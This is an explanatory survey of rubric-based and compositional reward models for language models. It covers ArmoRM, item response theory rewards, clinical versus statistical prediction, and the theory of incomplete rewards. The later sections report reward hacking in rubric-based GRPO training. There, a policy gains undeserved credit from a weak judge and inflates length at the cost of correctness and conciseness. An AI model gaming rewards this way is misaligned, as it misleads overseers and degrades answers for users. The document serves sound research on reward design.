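In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) chose 13 features by hand, including factuality, readability and "too long", and added the response's length. A language model scores each of the 13, and the reward is the weighted sum $\sum_k w_k s_k(x,y)$. They put this sum into the Bradley-Terry formula and use logistic regression to find the weights that best predict which response people preferred. The weights can be negative, so the preference data determine whether length raises or lowers the reward.

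With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, the largest fitted weight on one dataset went to helpfulness, at 0.246. With the smaller Flan-T5, it went to whether the response considered the context, at 0.420. The features and preference pairs were the same, so the weights must partly reflect how well each scorer measures each feature, not just what people care about. "Helpfulness" is also close to an overall verdict, so a large weight on it leaves much of the judgment to the scorer.

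With only 14 numbers to fit, the compositional model depended little on which pairs it was trained on. Go and colleagues trained two copies on separate sets of 10,000 pairs and had one copy choose the best of up to 256 responses. The other copy gave the chosen responses similar scores, while the scores of two ordinary reward models diverged in the same test. Claude 2, used in place of human raters, compared each model's choice from 16 responses with a random one from the same 16. On a dataset of assistant conversations, it preferred the compositional model's choice 74% of the time and the ordinary model's 59%, and it preferred Flan-T5's choice less often than either. On StackExchange questions the figures were 58% and 56%, too close to tell apart given the standard errors.

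Fitting can correct a poor guess about how much a criterion matters on average, but the weights are still the same for every request. Suppose an engineer and a pair of grandparents both ask about blockchain. If responses A and B get the same criterion scores for both requests, the model must rank them the same way for both. The difference between the requests can affect the ranking only through the scores, such as a score for attention to context.

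ArmoRM, from Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, removes that restriction. Its first stage predicts 19 ratings that existing datasets already contained, including UltraFeedback's four aspects, HelpSteer's five attributes and a safety label. A small network then reads the prompt and produces a weight $g_k(x)$ for each rating:

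$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\,\big(s_k(x,y)-\delta_k\, s_{\text{verbosity}}(x,y)\big),\qquad g_k(x)\ge 0,\quad \sum_k g_k(x)=1$$

Wang and colleagues train this network on preference pairs while holding the 19 predictors fixed. They call it a gating network, but it only sets weights and has no rule that cancels credit when a criterion fails. With suitable training pairs, it could learn to give plain language more weight when the prompt mentions grandparents.

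The $\delta_k$ term corrects for length. Most of the 19 ratings rise with verbosity, and because the weights can't be negative, they would pass that bias on to the reward. Wang and colleagues choose each $\delta_k$ so that, across UltraFeedback, the corrected rating has no rank correlation with verbosity. This removes the bias on average, but the same deduction applies when someone asks for a detailed guide and may need a long answer.

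ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model it was built on. The comparison does not include a version of ArmoRM with fixed weights, so it is unclear whether the gain comes from the 19 ratings or the changing weights. The network that sets the weights uses only the prompt. If it gives safety a low weight on maths questions, a dangerous aside in a maths answer will lower the score only a little.

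Weights that change with the prompt are also harder to inspect. A person can read Go and colleagues' 14 weights once and know how the scores combine on every prompt. ArmoRM's combination of its 19 scoring directions changes from prompt to prompt, so *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, offers an average of them only as an approximation.

### Criteria as exam questions

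Go and colleagues and Wang and colleagues fit weights to people's choices. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, instead ask how much each verdict reveals about a response's quality. They borrow a model from educational testing, in which a student's ability explains the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the response takes the student's place and the criteria are the exam questions. A response of quality $z$ passes criterion $k$ with probability

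$$P_k(z)=\Phi\big(a_k(z-b_k)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the S-shaped cumulative curve of the normal distribution. The difficulty $b_k$ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing. The discrimination $a_k$ is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. "Mentions that a blockchain stores records" would be easy, and "explains in plain words how strangers agree without anyone in charge" would be hard. "Has more than one paragraph" would probably have low discrimination, because good and bad responses pass it about equally often.

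Fixed points don't reflect either property. A designer sets them according to how much they think each criterion should count, usually before seeing any responses. If all eight responses in a group satisfy a criterion worth 5 points, those points don't help rank them. In Yazdani and colleagues' data, between 52% and 81% of criteria had the same verdict for every response in a group.

Their method drops the points and takes as the reward the quality that best explains all the verdicts together:

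$$\hat z=\arg\max_z\left[\sum_k \Big(v_k\log P_k(z)+(1-v_k)\log\big(1-P_k(z)\big)\Big)-\frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

Here $v_k$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the last term pulls the estimate towards an average response. A small network predicts $a_k$ and $b_k$ from the text of the prompt and the criterion, so the method also works on new rubrics.

The choice of curve matters more than it may seem. With the more common logistic curve, the best $z$ satisfies

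$$\sum_k a_k v_k=\sum_k a_k P_k(z)+\frac{z}{\sigma^2}$$

The right-hand side rises with $z$ and doesn't involve the verdicts, so the ranking depends only on $\sum_k a_k v_k$, which is again a weighted sum and doesn't include difficulty. With the normal curve, surprising verdicts count for more. For example, two criteria might have discrimination 1 and difficulties 0 and 2, with $\sigma$ set to 1. A response that passes only the easier one then gets about 0.43 and a response that passes only the harder one gets about 0.62, whereas equal points would tie them.

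With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, training on this reward produced responses that met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than training on ordinary points did, averaged over four datasets. On hard and very hard criteria in medicine and science, the lead was 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points. The share of available points earned also rose by 1.7 percentage points, so the gain didn't come just from meeting more light criteria at the expense of heavily weighted ones. But each condition had only one training run, so it's unclear how much of the gain was luck. The method also made almost no difference on two other policies (a loss of 0.2 on one and a gain of 0.1 on the other).

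Discrimination may also contribute less than difficulty. Yazdani and colleagues hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the rest. On a measure where guessing scores 50, the full model scored 79.5, and a version with every discrimination set to 1 scored 79.4. Knowing which verdicts are informative still saves money. When the judge checked only half of the criteria, chosen for how informative they were expected to be, the resulting policy scored within 0.1 points of one trained on ordinary points with every criterion checked.

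The model assumes all the criteria indicate one shared quality, so that a better response is more likely to pass each of them. This assumption fails when criteria conflict. Responses that explain hashes and consensus accurately will often use terms that grandparents can't follow, so responses that pass the jargon criterion may fail others. Because the model doesn't allow negative discrimination, fitting it to such responses would tend to push the jargon criterion's discrimination towards zero, and the criterion that matters most to these readers would hardly affect the reward. Points can at least record that a criterion is important, whereas discrimination mostly reflects how well it agrees with the others. Yazdani and colleagues suggest modelling several qualities when a rubric contains explicit trade-offs.

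The model also assumes that verdicts are independent once quality is known. Yazdani and colleagues found that pairs of criteria with very similar wording often broke this assumption. When a pair does, the model counts nearly the same evidence twice.

### Qualities that no criterion measures

None of these methods can distinguish between two responses that get the same score on every criterion. Suppose a third response, C, tells the notebook story as B does but condescends to the grandparents. It gets the same scores as B (0.5, 1 and 0.5), and therefore the same reward. Weights that change with the prompt don't help, because B and C answer the same prompt.

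Learned weights can temporarily hide a gap in the list of criteria. Suppose the list includes length but not condescension, and condescending responses in the preference data tend to be short. The fit will then give length more weight and predict people's choices better. A policy trained on that reward can raise its score by writing longer responses that are still condescending.

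## When restricting the criteria helps and when it sets a ceiling

Designers can add condescension to the list once they notice it, but a list of everything readers might care about would have hundreds of weights to fit, and with too few labels many of them would be badly wrong. A short list causes a permanent error by leaving criteria out, but it reduces the error from limited data. Whether the total error falls depends largely on the number of labels.

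### Estimation error and omitted qualities

Linear regression is the simplest case. Suppose each of $n$ labels equals a response's true quality plus random noise with variance $s^2$. A restricted model predicts quality from $k$ uncorrelated criteria, each with variance 1. The noise gives each fitted weight a squared error of about $s^2/n$, so the $k$ weights add about $s^2k/n$ to the average squared error of the predictions. The model also has a constant error $V$, the part of the variance in quality that no weighting of its criteria can reproduce.

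A flexible model can learn about any quality, so assume it has no constant error. It has much more to learn, though. Its effective dimension $D$ is roughly the number of independent ways in which the data can change its judgments, which may be far smaller than its number of parameters. The errors are then

$$E_{\text{restricted}}\approx\frac{s^2k}{n}+V,\qquad E_{\text{flexible}}\approx\frac{s^2D}{n}$$

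and the restricted model is more accurate as long as

$$n<\frac{s^2(D-k)}{V}$$

With $s^2=1$, $k=5$, $D=500$ and $V=0.05$, the errors cross at $495/0.05$, or 9,900 labels.

| Labels | Error of restricted model | Error of flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 0.500 |
| 5,000 | 0.051 | 0.100 |
| 9,900 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 100,000 | 0.050 | 0.005 |

If true quality has a variance of 1, a $V$ of 0.05 means that the five criteria account for 95% of it, and a list that good would be remarkable. If the criteria account for 80%, the crossing is at 2,475 labels, and if they account for 99%, it is at 49,500.

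Designers rarely know $V$, but the formula still helps them decide whether to collect more labels or add a criterion. At 1,000 labels, $V$ accounts for 0.050 of the restricted model's error of 0.055, so more labels would hardly improve it. A sixth criterion would add about 0.001 of estimation error, so it would be worth adding if it reduced $V$ by more than that.

Go and colleagues' two separately trained copies agreed closely, which suggests that the estimation error was small. Their agreement can't show how large $V$ was, because both copies omitted the same qualities.

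### Pretraining, bias and changing prompts

This example is simplified. Real reward models aren't linear, and a preference pair records only which response won, so 9,900 is not a reliable basis for a labelling budget.

Pretraining changes the comparison most. A language model that has already learned a good deal about clear writing has less to learn from preference labels, so its effective dimension is smaller. If pretraining cut $D$ from 500 to 50, the crossing would drop to 900 labels. The better results that Malik and colleagues got from the instruction-tuned version of Llama are consistent with this.

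A judge that works straight from its pretraining uses no preference labels for the task, so its errors are mostly constant. A rubric helps if the same judge makes smaller errors when scoring with it. This can vary by judge. Weng and colleagues found that a weaker judge did better with specific criteria, while a stronger one did better with a broad instruction. Pretraining can also lower the restricted model's $V$, because a capable judge may let an unlisted quality influence its score for a listed one.

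Biased labels can remove the crossing. Random mistakes raise $s^2$ but average out as labels accumulate, whereas a consistent preference for long answers remains however many labels are collected. Suppose this bias gives the flexible model a constant error of 0.08. The restricted model has no criterion for length, so the bias affects it only through criteria that tend to go with length. This adds 0.01 and brings its constant error to 0.06, so the flexible model's error stays higher with any number of labels. Preference-trained reward models do have biases of this kind. But designers have biases too, and one who likes long answers may include "thorough" in the list of criteria.

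$V$ changes when the prompts change. A list for general conversation might have a small $V$ until users start asking for summaries, when $V$ grows because the list has no criterion for faithfulness to the source. A flexible model may also do badly on summaries if its training data contained few of them. The designer can add a criterion for faithfulness without collecting labels, but has to notice the problem first. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives a discouraging example from medicine, where risk scores may stay unchanged for decades although they become ineffective within years.

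### Formulas and experts

Psychologists compared fixed formulas with expert judgment long before reward models existed. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl asked which gives more accurate predictions about people, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. He considered only cases with a few possible outcomes in which the expert and the formula had the same information. He concluded that the formula would do at least as well as the expert under those conditions.

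The earliest study he found dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored men seeking parole in Illinois on 21 yes-or-no factors, such as whether they had held a job, and added up the points, in effect using a rubric with equal weights. Of 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one reoffended, and of 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess's predictions of success on parole were right 86% of the time, against 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. His predictions of a violation were right 51% of the time, against 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while Burgess's method gave a prediction for everyone.

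Later reviews mostly agree with Meehl. Recht describes one from 2000 that covered 136 predictions. Formulas did clearly better than experts in 46% of them, about as well in 48%, and clearly worse in under 6%. In the most stringent sample that Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) assembled, statistical methods raised accuracy by 13%.

Recht thinks the formula wins almost by definition. Among people with the same recorded data $x$, some share $q_x$ will go on to reoffend. Under squared error, the best single prediction for the group is $q_x$, and past records are the obvious way to estimate it. An expert who departs from that rate without further information will do worse on average. Benchmark accuracy for reward models is also an average, so the same reasoning applies. But this reasoning supports any rule that fits past cases well, including one with millions of learned parameters.

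The argument for short lists comes from later work. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reported how well experts and several kinds of weighted sum predicted known outcomes, using correlations, where 1 is perfect prediction.

| What they predicted | Judges | Sum fitted to the judges' predictions | Sum with equal weights | Sum fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
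|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 | Not reported |

The weights fitted to the judges' predictions resemble those a designer fits to preference labels. In every row, sums using these weights predicted better than the judges, presumably because a formula applies the same policy each time, but worse than sums using equal weights. Even random weights did about as well as the fitted ones, provided each variable counted in the right direction. Some of the evidence is thin. For example, the 0.19 for how well an admissions committee had predicted faculty ratings comes from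 only 23 of the 111 students.

Dawes advises having at least 15 or 20 observations per weight before expecting fitted weights to beat equal ones. The results in the table roughly agree. Fitting to outcomes worked best on the psychiatric data, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or about 78 patients per weight. The Illinois data had 90 students and 10 variables, only nine students per weight, and equal weights did better there. By this rule, five criteria would need 75 to 100 labels and 500 features would need 7,500 to 10,000, though preference pairs carry less information than the measured outcomes in these studies.

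Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing and coding the right variables but bad at combining them. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, expert doctors coded features of 193 patients' biopsies and rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did predict survival.

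Sometimes a very short list of criteria is enough. Dawes tried to predict whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they fought from how often they made love. Only two of 30 happy couples fought more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did. In a second sample, the difference correlated at 0.40 with happiness, though neither frequency was a significant predictor alone.

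His example of how the Denver police chose a bullet in the 1970s is closer to reward design. The police and their critics had been arguing over particular bullets. Two researchers instead asked the policymakers what mattered, and they named stopping power, risk of serious injury and danger to bystanders. The researchers then had ballistics experts rate the bullets on each criterion. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively and was less likely to injure them than the one in use, and the city adopted it. The weights mattered little here, because any sensible weighting would have led to one of the same eight bullets.

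The choice of weights usually matters little if the criteria don't conflict. If $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated and vary equally, the sums $X+2Y$ and $2X+Y$ still have a correlation of 0.80. But if $X$ and $Y$ have a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between the sums falls to 0.50, and at −0.8 it falls to zero. Accuracy and freedom from jargon may well conflict in explanations of blockchain for grandparents, so Dawes's result is less reassuring there. He also assumes that more of each variable is better regardless of the others, which isn't true of length.

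The division of labour carries over to reward models most directly, with a judge scoring the criteria and a program adding up the scores. The formula's advantage may be smaller there. Dawes found no study in which experts beat a formula when both used the same coded information, but a judge that reads the whole response has more information than its criterion scores contain. The doctors also had more information, because they had seen the biopsies themselves, and it didn't help them. But a strong language model may combine what it reads better than they did, and the results for Weng and colleagues' stronger judge suggest this.

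Dawes also warns against assuming that a better method could predict whatever a formula misses. A dean dismissed a formula's correlation of 0.4, twice the admissions committee's, saying "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variance was better than explaining 4%, and asked why anyone thought the other 84% was predictable. Similarly, if a rubric agrees with 70% of human preferences, some of the remaining 30% probably comes from disagreement among labellers, which adding criteria would not fix.

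### The broken leg

Meehl's best-known example is a case where a person should overrule the formula. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but anyone who knows he has a broken leg this Friday should ignore that rate when predicting whether he will go.

Suppose a user asks for a quick noodle recipe and mentions that her son is allergic to peanuts. If the criteria are clear steps, correct quantities and sensible cooking times, a recipe with peanut sauce can get full marks. A judge that detects the allergy problem should override the total score.

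Meehl accepted that experts sometimes notice such things, but he wanted to count how often they are right when they overrule the formula. Suppose one comparison in 100 is a broken-leg case like the peanut recipe, which the formula always gets wrong, and the formula gets 80% of ordinary comparisons right. A judge that overrides the formula only in broken-leg cases, and gets them right, gains one percentage point of accuracy. If it also overrides nine ordinary comparisons in every 100 and is right in 65% of them, it loses 1.35 points there, for a net loss of 0.35 points. A designer could allow overrides for a few serious, recognisable facts, such as an allergy, and allow more only if the judge's record supports it.

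Exceptions can also be unfair to the other candidates. Dawes points out that when a committee admits a low-scoring applicant for some special talent, it must reject a higher-scoring one, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. GRPO has the same problem, since raising one response's reward lowers the standing of the others in its group. A judge that is allowed to reward unlisted merits should look for them in every response.

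### Sadler's objections to preset criteria

A list of criteria can be good even if it misses a few rare but decisive facts. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that preset criteria have a more fundamental problem when used to grade essays, designs and other student work with no single right answer. He reports, from conversations with academics, that graders often find a piece brilliant although it isn't outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre although it scores well on all of them. Many then adjust the criterion scores until the total matches their overall view. A language-model judge that sees the whole response might do the same, and its criterion scores would then be a poor guide to why it preferred a response.

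One premise of Sadler's argument is that any list of criteria is a sample. Published lists for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, while a collection he had assembled earlier had more than 50. He would call a list sufficient only if nobody could find an outstanding piece that fails to excel on some criterion, or a poor piece that is strong on all of them. Few lists could pass that test, but a list can fail it and still have a small $V$. Many of the 50 criteria overlap, so a well-chosen six may capture most of the variation. The remaining errors fall on unusual work, and an average can hide them.

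One of his objections is that criteria overlap. After graders have scored a few criteria, they find that a later one no longer seems to have a distinct meaning. This makes the separate scores poor feedback for students, and one fault can count twice. Overlap harms the ranking less, because weights matter least when scores on the criteria rise and fall together.

He also argues that some qualities can't be put into words, so a written list can't include them. This seems to be his strongest premise, and it favours learning from preferences, because labellers can prefer a response without being able to say why. It gives less support to an individual judge who claims to see such a quality. Meehl's reply still applies, since someone can check how often such claims are right.

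Sadler objects to adding up criterion scores because it treats equal steps on a scale as equally valuable and lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. He says good presentation shouldn't earn credit for an essay that barely addresses the question. Gates and prerequisites can express that rule, but strict versions did worse than plain sums in tests by Huang and colleagues and by Lv and colleagues.

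His last premise concerns interactions, where two or more qualities together are worth more or less than their separate scores suggest. Six criteria have 15 possible pairs and 42 larger combinations. A simple sum of the criteria can still come close to the true value. In the ellipse experiment that Dawes reports, the true value consisted entirely of interactions: three features were multiplied in pairs and the products added. An equally weighted sum of the features still had a correlation of 0.97 with that value. Where a sum is less accurate, designers with enough labels can fit the interactions. In the worked example, fitting all 63 terms (the six criteria and their combinations) would add only about 0.006 of estimation error at 9,900 labels, but the terms would still leave out any quality missing from the original six.

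Sadler gives three reasons why Meehl's work doesn't transfer to grading: the criteria aren't measured quantities, the choice of criteria and weights is discretionary, and there is no independent outcome to check the formula against. The last reason matters most for reward models. Parole boards eventually learn who reoffended, but a condolence letter can be checked only against people's opinions of it. If researchers test a rubric against overall human preferences, they have already taken holistic judgment as the standard, so every disagreement counts against the rubric.

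One difficulty he describes doesn't arise for a reward model. A teacher who announces the criteria has in effect promised to use no others, so she can't give credit for a merit she notices only while grading. Designers make no such promise to a policy, so they can revise the criteria between training runs.

Sadler concludes that holistic grading can give the truer result "in principle", because it can take more into account, but he doesn't test this. He also lists its known faults: a run of excellent essays lowers the mark of the next average one, graders drift towards leniency or severity, and their opinion of a student affects the grade. He expects at least some of these faults to affect scores on single criteria too.

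A rubric can also make grading consistent without making it measure the right thing. In *The challenges of changing teaching assistants' grading practices*, Marshman, Sayer and colleagues gave physics teaching assistants a rubric meant to reward evidence of understanding. Many of the assistants applied it consistently to similar solutions but didn't require students to show that evidence.

### The Bitter Lesson

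Sutton (2019) argues from history in *The Bitter Lesson* that building human knowledge into AI systems always helps in the short term, but the gains then plateau and the approach can even hold back progress. He argues that methods that use growing computing power eventually win. In chess, a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed about 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search. Speech recognition and computer vision followed the same pattern.

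In the worked example, the plateau is $V$, and designers who keep their five criteria once they have more than 9,900 labels are making the mistake Sutton describes. If stronger judges generally do better with a broad instruction than with detailed criteria, many current rubrics will also become a handicap as judges improve.

But the successes Sutton describes depended on a reliable signal. A Go program that plays millions of games against itself gets the correct result of each one. More computing power can also produce millions of preference labels from a language model, but if that model favours confident prose, all of the labels will share that bias. Human labels don't get cheaper with faster chips, and they can share a bias too. For open-ended responses, then, the flexible model may run out of unbiased labels well before it outperforms the fixed list of criteria.

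Sutton is also writing about how a system should solve a problem, and says little about who defines success. The Go programs worked out their own strategy, but people supplied the rules for winning. A rubric criterion such as "uses headings" is a guess about strategy, and a better judge may well make it unnecessary. "Does not invent facts" is closer to a rule of the game, so a designer might reasonably keep it even with many more labels.

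## Training against an incomplete set of criteria

A rubric without the criterion "does not invent facts" can still rank most responses well, because models that write clear and complete answers usually get the facts right too. That correlation may not hold after training, which makes high-scoring responses more common. If a policy can score higher on completeness by adding claims it can't support, nothing in the reward discourages it.

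### Two qualities and one reward

In the simplest case, a response has a listed quality $a$, such as completeness, and an unlisted quality $b$, such as brevity. They share 10 units of a scarce resource, such as the reader's time, so $a+b=10$. The response is worth $\sqrt a+\sqrt b$ to the reader, but the reward is only $\sqrt a$. The square roots mean that each additional unit of a quality adds less than the one before.

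| $a$ | $b$ | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

A policy that starts at $a=2$ is too brief, so training on the incomplete reward helps at first. Shifting a little from $b$ to $a$ changes the true value by $\frac{1}{2\sqrt a}-\frac{1}{2\sqrt b}$ per unit, a gain of 0.18 at $a=2$ and a loss of 0.33 at $a=9$. The reward rises throughout, so we can't tell from it that the true value peaks at $a=5$.

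This reward would rank every pair correctly on a benchmark containing only responses with $a$ between 1 and 5, but it would rank every pair wrongly on responses with $a$ between 5 and 10. Similarly, if designers estimate the constant error $V$ from the regression example on responses written before training, the estimate may not hold for responses written after it.

### Paying for only some of the work

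Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem in employment contracts where the employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, a larger bonus for the measured work draws effort away from the rest. For example, teachers paid by their students' test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. When the unmeasured work matters enough, the best contract may be a flat wage, provided the worker will do a reasonable job without a bonus.

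The nearest equivalent in training is to optimise less, by stopping early or penalising movement away from the original policy. This also works only if the original policy already has a reasonable amount of the unlisted quality.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result about AI systems. In their model, the world has $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U$ rises with every one of them. A state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s)\le 0$, and $C$ also rises with every attribute, so past a certain point more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The system's reward covers fewer than $L$ attributes, and it is continuous and rises with each one it covers. The system optimises until it reaches the highest feasible reward.

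If this process settles on a single state, every unlisted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could increase the reward by slightly lowering an unlisted attribute and using the freed resources to raise a listed one. In the two-quality example, this state is $a=10$ and $b=0$.

Ending at the floor may not be a disaster, and in the example it costs about a quarter of the starting value. The main theorem gives the condition under which the loss can be as large as you like. For every utility level $u$, the set

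$$\{s : C(s)\le 0 \text{ and } U(s)\ge u\}$$

must be compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The condition holds if and only if, for every $u$, every such incomplete reward and every unlisted attribute, optimisation drives utility down to $u$ or below whenever that attribute's floor is low enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give three conditions that together guarantee compactness. First, utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. Second, the utility gained per unit of cost never rises as an attribute grows, and shrinks towards zero. Third, the cost of adding more of an attribute stays above some positive minimum.

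The floor matters because a quality that goes below zero can do harm, which we can model by making each quality worth $1-e^{-x}$ instead of $\sqrt x$. At the start, with $a=2$ and $b=8$, the response is worth 1.86. Training lowers this to 1.00 if $b$ can't fall below 0, and to about −146 if $b$ can fall to −5.

### Where language models may not fit the theorem

The most doubtful condition for language models is that trade-offs are unavoidable. Few policies write as well as they could, so training can often improve accuracy and clarity together. Trade-offs become unavoidable only when a policy is close to its best. Some may matter early, though, because length limits and readers' patience are constraints from the start.

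The theorem also assumes that the reward always rises when a listed attribute does. But a rubric of yes-or-no criteria has a maximum score, and a policy that has reached it earns no more reward by sacrificing other qualities. If the criterion for completeness in the example were fully met at $a=5$, training could stop at the best point. In practice, policies may stay far from the maximum. In one of the medical experiments described below, the trained policy never earned more than about 38% of the available marks from a panel of strong judges.

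Unlisted attributes also don't affect the reward in the theorem, but a judge's scores for listed criteria may partly reflect those attributes. This gives some protection, but it isn't reliable.

Real training also stops before the reward is as high as possible. In the example, the policy is still better than it was at the start if training stops anywhere before $a=8$. Finally, the theorem predicts a large loss only if the floor is low. Low floors seem plausible for some qualities but not others. A false answer about drug doses could kill someone, while a dull answer is at worst useless. The theorem therefore can't predict how much a given training run will lose, and finding out takes an experiment.

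### Mistaken verdicts and missing criteria

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. A policy can hack this kind of reward by getting credit for criteria it hasn't met, or by meeting the criteria at the expense of qualities they leave out. They measured the two separately.

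To find mistaken verdicts, Mahmoud and colleagues kept the prompts, responses and rubrics the same and changed only the judge. The judge during training was either GPT-4o-mini, which is weak and cheap, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the verdicts. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit and calculated

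$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}N_{ik}J_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}N_{ik}}$$

where $w_{ik}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for prompt $i$. $N_{ik}$ is 1 if the training judge now gives credit that it didn't give at the previous check, and $J_{ik}$ is 1 if all three panel members reject that credit. The rate is the weighted share of new credit that the whole panel considers undeserved.

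| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's scores levelled off. Exploitation rose similarly in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. Mahmoud and colleagues say the drop erased 25% of the gain, but by their scores it was about 19%. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316, close to its peak.

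Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of the roughly 53,000 undeserved credits, the response met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response had only implied or left unsupported. In the remaining 29%, the response was on the right topic but didn't make the precise claim the criterion required.

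Some apparent mistakes by the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, may be errors by the panel. The judge's verdicts matched those of medical and science experts about as well as the panel members' verdicts did.

To find missing criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the final medical policy trained with the strong judge to the model it started from. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without it. The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, may explain this reversal.

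| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

With a strong judge, the remaining fault was therefore the incomplete rubrics. Training with the strong judge did less damage than training with the weak one. Overall quality fell by 0.95 points rather than 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 rather than 1.65 in science. But the original model still won most comparisons in all four runs.

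Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what the rubrics reward. In a sample of nearly 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or some formatting, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Gunjal and colleagues had recommended negative criteria for common or serious errors, but listing all the ways an answer could mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should contain.

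This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. Nobody retrained the policy on rubrics that gave more weight to avoiding errors, and each condition had only one training run. The judges without the rubric were also instructed to consider completeness, correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. So the comparison is partly between a detailed list with almost nothing about length and a short universal list that includes it. On HealthBench questions, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24, which suggests that the size of the drop depends heavily on the prompts.

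Mahmoud and colleagues devised a check for deciding when to stop training, but it has a related limitation. They show the policy the rubric, have it write responses, and then calculate how probable those responses would be if the policy couldn't see the rubric. A higher probability means the policy has learned more of the rubric. Within each run, this measure correlated with the panel's rubric scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked at about the same time as they did, so it can show when a weak judge has stopped helping. But because it tracks the rubric, it can't show that the rubric is incomplete. In the runs with the strong judge, it kept improving until the end.

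Yu and colleagues found a similar limit with their image models. Checking criteria with programs where possible helped reduce false credit, but rubrics that omitted intermediate evidence or reasoning could still limit the policy's improvement.

### Errors among the best responses

A designer with limited time could try to fix the rubric's mistakes about bad responses or its mistakes about good ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that mistakes about good ones matter far more. Their argument starts from a standard form of training that maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy $\pi_0$. The ideal result is

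$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta=0.1$, raising a response's reward from 0.5 to 1 multiplies its relative probability by about 148. The trained policy therefore writes mostly high-scoring responses, and it hardly matters how the reward ranks the ones it no longer writes.

To make this exact, Zhang and colleagues assume that the true quality of the original policy's responses is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The reward is a function $f$ of true quality that may change the order of the responses but leaves the scores evenly spread. The distance between the trained and original policies then doesn't depend on $f$, and the trained policy's chance of beating the original is

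$$\int_0^1 q(s)\,w(s)\,ds,\qquad w(s)=\frac{e^{s/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt}$$

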